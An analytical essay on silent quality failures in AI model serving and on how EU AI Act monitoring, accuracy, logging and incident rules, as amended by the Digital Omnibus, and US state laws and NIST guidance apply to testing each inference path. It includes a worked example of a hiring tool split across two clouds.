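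For open-weight models, a marketplace can show the numeric format each host uses. OpenRouter lets customers restrict requests to hosts that report certain formats, and has an "unknown" category for hosts that don't report one. A customer who avoids 4-bit hosts rules out one possible cause of poor answers. However, the format label doesn't show how carefully the host quantized the model, whether it compressed the cache, or whether its chat template works. Oliva found that parsers cause more tool-call errors than quantization, which suggests that customers should not choose a host by this label alone.

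A label also gives auditors a specific claim to check. For example, SiliconFlow advertised 8-bit serving, and its replies were consistent with that. The same replies from a host that advertised BF16 would have been evidence that its label was false.

### Reasons to disclose less

A host may regard its serving configuration as a trade secret because good settings save money and competitors would like to know them. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse its production traffic and adjust settings such as batching for each type of workload, and reports that a series of improvements made token generation over 15% more efficient. OpenAI also treats some of what it tells evaluators as confidential. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

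A provider could give customers a configuration number that changes whenever the serving settings do. Customers could then match a drop in quality to the date of a change without needing the settings themselves, and competitors would learn almost nothing. The numeric format is also hard to keep secret, at least for heavily quantized models, because outsiders can often distinguish such a model from the original with an audit that costs a dollar.

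Security is a stronger reason to withhold details. If a host publishes its exact software versions, attackers can look up known flaws in them, and if it lists which paths lack a safeguard, people who want to misuse the model will use those paths. But a company can describe the effect of a safeguard without explaining how to evade it. The July system card, for instance, says that new cybersecurity safeguards for Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. It warns that they may also obstruct legitimate users, who can retry their prompts on a less capable model.

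A company that adjusts batching for every type of workload makes too many small changes to usefully announce each one. It could instead announce any change to a documented limit or default, such as the cut in Codex's context limit, and any other change that shifts a test score by more than the score normally varies on a healthy path. It would not need to announce a new batch size that doesn't affect the scores.

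Advance notice would also interfere with experiments and canary releases. If a company tells customers that it has reduced the model's reasoning effort, some will think the answers are worse whether or not they are, and the company will learn less from their ratings. It could publish the dates and the share of customers affected afterwards, which would still help customers trying to explain an earlier drop in quality.

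Many customers will ignore notices. Anthropic's message about the lower default effort in Claude Code, for example, did not prevent complaints. Software can detect changes for them if each reply carries a code that identifies the serving configuration. OpenAI added such a code, called a system fingerprint, to some API replies in 2023. A customer's program can record the code and rerun a regression suite whenever the code changes, which costs much less than running the suite every day.

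If a company publishes test results for each path, customers may read too much into small differences. Suppose it publishes scores for 144 paths, each tested on its own random set of 200 questions, and the true accuracy of every path is 90%. By chance alone, the best and worst scores would typically be about 11 percentage points apart. Customers would switch to the paths that scored well and complain about the ones that scored badly. With 4,400 questions per path, the gap would shrink to about 2.4 points. A company that publishes such results should give the margin of error and the test date, and avoid ranking paths whose scores are too close to tell apart.

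### Voluntary practice and contracts

Companies mostly provide status pages, changelogs, configuration codes and format labels voluntarily, so they can usually change or drop them at will. The law imposes separate duties, but these mainly concern documentation for regulators and for companies that build on a model, not notices to end users.

A customer with enough bargaining power can make a voluntary practice binding by putting it in a contract. Ordinary service agreements tend to promise availability, which a silent failure does not breach. A hospital that uses a model to summarize patient records could also ask for a named host and numeric format, two weeks' notice before default settings change, and a report within a day of any confirmed drop in quality on the inference path it uses. It would also need the right to stay on the old configuration while it tests the new one, since notice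 is of little use if the hospital has no alternative when the change arrives.

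## What the law requires after launch

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main American laws on advanced AI expressly require a company to test every inference path. The AI Act comes closest, because Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on a system's performance after it is on sale. No court or official guidance has settled whether that data has to cover each path separately.

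The duty applies only to high-risk AI systems. Some are high-risk because they are used in fields listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Others are high-risk because they are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Ordinary coding assistants belong to neither group, so Article 72 would not have covered the faults in Claude Code and Codex. It would cover a recruitment company that used the same models to assess job applicants.

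### Article 72, paragraph by paragraph

The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the nature of the technology and the risks of the AI system. *Article 72* does not mention company size, so a five-person firm whose tool screens thousands of applicants can't justify thin monitoring by its size alone.

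The main duty is in the second paragraph, which requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Only waiting for complaints would probably not count as active monitoring. The data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work, or from other sources. It must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's technical requirements, including those on accuracy.

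It is less clear whether canary prompts count as post-market monitoring. The Act's definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 72*, is collecting and reviewing "experience gained from the use of" a system. A canary prompt is a test rather than use by a customer, but the second paragraph of Article 72 allows data from other sources, and a test sent through the live interface measures performance. Recital 155, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, describes the aim as improving systems and correcting problems in good time. Canary prompts serve that aim, so a provider could reasonably include them in its monitoring, though probably not rely on them alone.

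The third paragraph requires a written plan, which becomes part of the system's technical documentation. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template and list of elements for the plan by 2 February 2026. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, replaced this with guidance and a template due by 2 September 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) describes the new template as voluntary in its recitals and says the change lets providers tailor monitoring to their organisation. A binding list could have required separate results for each host, which providers now have more freedom to leave out.

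To avoid duplication, the fourth paragraph lets a medical device manufacturer that already has a monitoring plan under product law add the AI elements to that plan, provided that the protection is equivalent. Banks and other financial institutions have a similar option for some systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. A manufacturer that extends its old plan should check that it suits software on somebody else's servers, because a plan for physical devices may not allow for a change that a cloud host makes overnight.

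### Accuracy, logs and deployers

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform "consistently" in those respects throughout its lifecycle. The provider must declare the system's level of accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to faults and inconsistencies within it or its environment. This rule would cover a compiler fault like the one that made Claude drop its most probable token, even if the compiler counted as part of the environment.

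Article 15 gives no figure for how far accuracy may differ between two chips or two hosts. Under Recital 74, the required level of accuracy depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, which leaves room for dispute. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The European Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually narrow the dispute.

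Article 15 also suggests backup systems as a way to achieve robustness. A company that adds a second cloud in case the first fails will survive more outages, but it also adds an inference path. If the company uses that path only in emergencies, the path will carry too little customer traffic to reveal a silent failure beforehand.

To compare paths, a provider needs to know which one produced each result. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, partly to support post-market monitoring. But for most systems, it doesn't list the fields a log must contain. A log could record the time of a decision and the applicant's file number but omit the host, and the provider couldn't tell whether the errors came from one cloud or both.

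Article 17 requires a quality management system with written procedures for testing before, during and after development that state how often the tests will run. Under the amended wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers implement these procedures in proportion to the size of their organisation, but all must keep the rigour that compliance requires.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions for use, pass relevant information to the provider, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. An employer will usually look for what the instructions describe, and may not report a sudden change in the share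 of rejected applicants if the instructions don't cover it.

### Reports of serious incidents

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused it. The article also sets final deadlines, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

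| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The term "serious incident" covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A hiring tool that began to discriminate might qualify, but a drop in accuracy, such as more spelling mistakes, would not in itself.

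Even a harmful fault triggers no reporting deadline while nobody knows about it. Claude's routing fault began on 5 August 2025, and complaints jumped 24 days later. The provider of a high-risk system could miss a similar fault for weeks without being late with a report. Incident reporting therefore depends on monitoring to detect faults.

Article 73 also complicates the usual advice to undo a bad change immediately. During its investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who wipes a faulty server may destroy evidence. The article allows an incomplete initial report, so a provider can notify the authorities quickly, save a copy of the configuration and then restore the old version. But a cloud host might replace the faulty software during routine maintenance without knowing about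 the investigation.

The European Commission was due to issue guidance on reporting serious AI incidents by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus became law.

### When the duties begin

The Omnibus postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

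| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Template for the monitoring plan | 2 February 2026, binding | 2 September 2027, voluntary |
| Accuracy, logging, quality management and deployers' duties, for uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 72 and 73 | 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2026 on paper, but see below |

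The last row is odd because the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, while Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. They therefore keep the general starting date of 2 August 2026, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* still shows. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists both articles as in force. On that literal reading, the Omnibus brought monitoring forward by a year for AI in regulated products, although it was meant to delay the rules.

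In slides from December 2025, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the Commission pointed out that the definition of a high-risk system is in one of the postponed sections. Until that section applies, no system legally counts as high-risk, so duties for high-risk systems elsewhere in the Act may apply but bind nobody. The slides were about the proposal, but the final law postpones the same sections.

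The Commission's view is more convincing because Article 72 requires a provider to evaluate compliance with requirements that don't yet apply, for a class of systems that doesn't yet legally exist. For a hiring tool, monitoring will therefore matter from 2 December 2027, three months after the guidance is due. Under the original timetable, providers would have had the template six months before the duties began.

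Many older systems will remain exempt for longer. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market before the starting date, the high-risk rules apply only if it later changes the design significantly. The recitals extend this exemption to later units of the same type and model. They do not specify whether moving to another cloud, or from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, counts as a design change, and a company that wants to keep its exemption has a reason to say that it doesn't. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

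### Does continuous compliance cover every path?

A provider should test every path because the accuracy it promises applies to every customer. If its instructions state 95% accuracy, that figure applies even to an employer whose applications go to the less reliable host. Article 15 requires consistent performance, and a system that is accurate in one data centre but not in another does not perform consistently. Under Annex IV of the Act, the technical documentation must also describe the relevant software versions, the forms in which the provider sells the system, and the hardware on which it is meant to run. A provider that lists two kinds of hardware and monitors only one can't show that the system complies on the other.

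The first argument for leaving the method to the provider is the word "proportionate". Article 72 requires "relevant" data and does not mention hosts, chips or test prompts. Article 15 requires providers to design and develop a system so that it performs consistently, and they could do this by testing new configurations before launch and limiting the number they use. The Omnibus also dropped the binding template to give providers more flexibility, and it would be strange to read a detailed testing schedule into the law just after legislators removed the power to impose a common format.

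These arguments partly concern different questions. The wording supports the stricter view that the provider must be able to evaluate the whole system as customers receive it. It also supports the more flexible view of how to do so, because the provider can use deployers' records, samples of real decisions or artificial tests. A provider could probably defend testing a rarely used path once a month, but would have more trouble defending a plan that produced no information about a path that handled a fifth of all decisions.

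### A hiring tool on two clouds

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads job applications and decides which applicants meet the job's minimum requirements. Another company made the underlying model, and two clouds host it. The tool's provider sends 80% of applications to Cloud A and 20% to Cloud B. The provider can't see either cloud's chips, batch sizes or numeric formats.

One night Cloud B updates its software, and the new version silently cuts off long applications. These make up 15% of the total. The tool used to judge 95% of all applications correctly, long or short, but on Cloud B it now judges only 55% of the long ones correctly. The effect looks very different depending on how the provider groups its data:

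| Data the provider examines | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| All applications, both clouds | 95% | 93.8% |
| All applications on Cloud B | 95% | 89% |
| Long applications on Cloud B | 95% | 55% |

Suppose the provider checks a random sample of 500 decisions each month without separating them by cloud. It would expect 475 correct decisions before the update and 469 after. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the provider would probably see nothing wrong. Its monitoring would be active and systematic, and the provider might sincerely consider it proportionate.

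Suppose the provider also sends the same 400 artificial applications to each cloud every week, 60 of them long. The expected number of correct answers among the long applications falls from 57 to 33 on Cloud B and stays at 57 on Cloud A. The provider would notice the drop in the first week. It would not need access to the servers, because it decides which cloud receives each application. Cost would not justify skipping the test either, because 800 requests a week is very few.

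The fault could matter legally as well as technically. Older applicants tend to have longer work histories, so the tool might now reject more of them. EU law prohibits age discrimination in employment, and a breach could make this a serious incident. Because the provider has to evaluate the system's accuracy for the applicants who go to Cloud B, I would—

expect a regulator to find the pooled sample inadequate here, given how easily the provider could separate the two clouds.

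The provider's tests could still miss a fault that affects only part of a cloud. Suppose Cloud B spreads requests over ten equal groups of servers and updates only one of them. About six of the 60 long test applications would reach that group each week, and the fault would cause only two or three extra mistakes. The provider would not know that the groups existed or which one had answered. Without help from Cloud B's operator, it could not comply with a rule that required it to test every configuration inside Cloud B.

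### What the hosts must provide

Article 25(4) is supposed to secure that help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a component or service for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. A cloud host that runs the model supplies such a service, so the hiring company would need an agreement with each host. The agreement could give the company notice of software updates, a code that identifies the configuration behind each reply, and a way to send tests to each group of servers.

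The Omnibus strengthened this rule by adding AI models by name to the list of supplies and setting fines for breaches of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) had already interpreted the earlier word "components" to include models. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* shows that the original legislators also wanted suppliers to give providers technical access.

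The rule still lets the parties decide what the agreement contains. A large cloud company may offer a small hiring company standard terms that commit it to little, and the Act also protects the cloud company's trade secrets. The new fines improve the smaller company's position somewhat, because both sides must reach an adequate agreement.

Developers of free and open-source tools are exempt from the duty to assist, but makers of general-purpose models are not. If the hiring company ran an open-weight model itself with vLLM, the model's maker could owe it assistance, but vLLM's developers would not. If vLLM had a fault, as happened with Kimi K2's tool calls, the company would have to find the fault itself or rely on volunteers and the model's maker.

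If a company turns another's general AI system into a high-risk one, for example by selling a chatbot as a recruitment tool, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give the new provider targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

The regulator also depends on who made the model. In the example, national authorities would supervise the hiring company, but if the model's own maker sold the tool, the Commission's AI Office would normally supervise it. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to the system and order a company to keep its records. During an investigation, it can also make a company's promises legally binding. It could do this with a promise to test every path continuously, like the one Anthropic made voluntarily in 2025, if the promise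 helped the company comply with the Act.

### General-purpose models

Articles 53 and 55 apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, who are usually the model makers. A host that only runs an open-weight model does not have these duties. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Quantization takes far less, so a host could serve a poor 4-bit copy of a model without becoming its provider.

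Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation up to date for the authorities and to explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it. This explanation includes relevant software versions and the maximum size of inputs. The hiring company should therefore be able to learn the length of the longest job application the model can read, but not necessarily that one cloud accepts only shorter ones.

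Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, which may pose systemic risks such as helping people to build biological weapons. Their providers must evaluate the models, reduce these risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Unlike Article 15, Article 55 does not require consistent accuracy. A model that wrote worse code for a month would inconvenience its users but would not create a systemic risk.

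Many of these providers follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that helps them show compliance. Its safety and security chapter commits them to monitoring their models after release. The suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for people who report faults, and log analysis that protects privacy. A company that builds its own products on its model must monitor the model inside those products, so a harness like Claude Code's would be in scope. The chapter does not require separate tests of each chip, region or host.

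Providers who sign the chapter also give the AI Office a model report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable. They must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation, such as new tools or a large increase in the computing power the model uses to answer. If they plan such a change, they must finish the update before releasing the change. For their most capable models, they must normally send an updated report at least every six months.

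These triggers mainly cover changes that make a model more dangerous. Most known serving faults made models less capable, which would rarely increase the risk of a biological attack. A serving fault would matter under the Code if it weakened a safeguard, for example if one path skipped the filter that blocks dangerous requests or a quantized copy refused them less often. Model makers who want to comply therefore have a reason to run safety tests on each path, even though the Code does not require it.

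The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risks, restrict a model or order its withdrawal, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission says its first choice is technical discussions with companies, and that it uses formal powers where these are not enough. Companies that build on a model can report suspected breaches by its provider through a dedicated channel (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The hiring company could use this channel if the model's documentation was out of date, but a complaint that a cloud provider had quantized the model badly would probably fall outside it.

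### American state laws and NIST

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of very large models. All of them must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and the biggest companies must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer has to decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, and the law does not mention changes of chip, host or numeric format.

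New York's RAISE Act, which its governor signed in December 2025, is similar but shortens the usual deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It doesn't mention serving configurations either. Both laws concern catastrophes, so a model that misjudged job applications would not normally fall under them.

Voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, also covers ordinary performance. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023 recommends monitoring a system and its components in production, measuring performance under conditions similar to actual use, and monitoring pre-trained models as part of regular maintenance. A company could reasonably conclude that it should test the paths its customers use, although the framework does not list them. A 2026 NIST report on the challenges of monitoring deployed AI systems is more directly relevant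 because it treats consistent service across a system's infrastructure as something to monitor separately, but it only describes the problems and does not require a test.

### Arguments for stricter and lighter duties

The strongest reason for a stricter rule is that people harmed by a silent failure often can't detect it. A rejected job applicant, for example, sees one decision and never learns which cloud produced it. Voluntary disclosure to customers doesn't help that applicant, and the incident rules don't help until somebody discovers the fault. A provider that examines only pooled results may never find it.

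MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reports that European Parliament officials provisionally agreed to extend the duty to cooperate to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The final law contains both changes. They give providers of high-risk systems more help from their suppliers, but those providers still decide how closely to monitor each inference path.

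Supporters of lighter duties can cite the Omnibus's own recitals, according to which late standards and unprepared authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected, and the EU should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary. A fixed list of paths would also become outdated, since hosts change their software far more often than legislators amend a law. Full testing of every path costs a small host much more, relative to its traffic, than it costs a large one. And a company that tests only to satisfy a regulator can choose prompts that are too easy.

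These are good arguments against prescribing a testing schedule, but weaker ones against requiring providers to know which paths they use. A monitoring plan could list the hosts and configurations the provider knows about, state which ones the provider tests, and explain why the rest are left out. Logs could record the host behind each decision. Both measures would cost little, and in the hiring example the host's name alone would let the provider separate Cloud B's errors from Cloud A's. The Commission could include both in its voluntary template without another change in the law. It is also preparing guidelines on suppliers' responsibilities and on substantial modifications, according to a list on IPEX, a site where EU parliaments exchange documents. These guidelines could clarify when a change in serving requires a new assessment.
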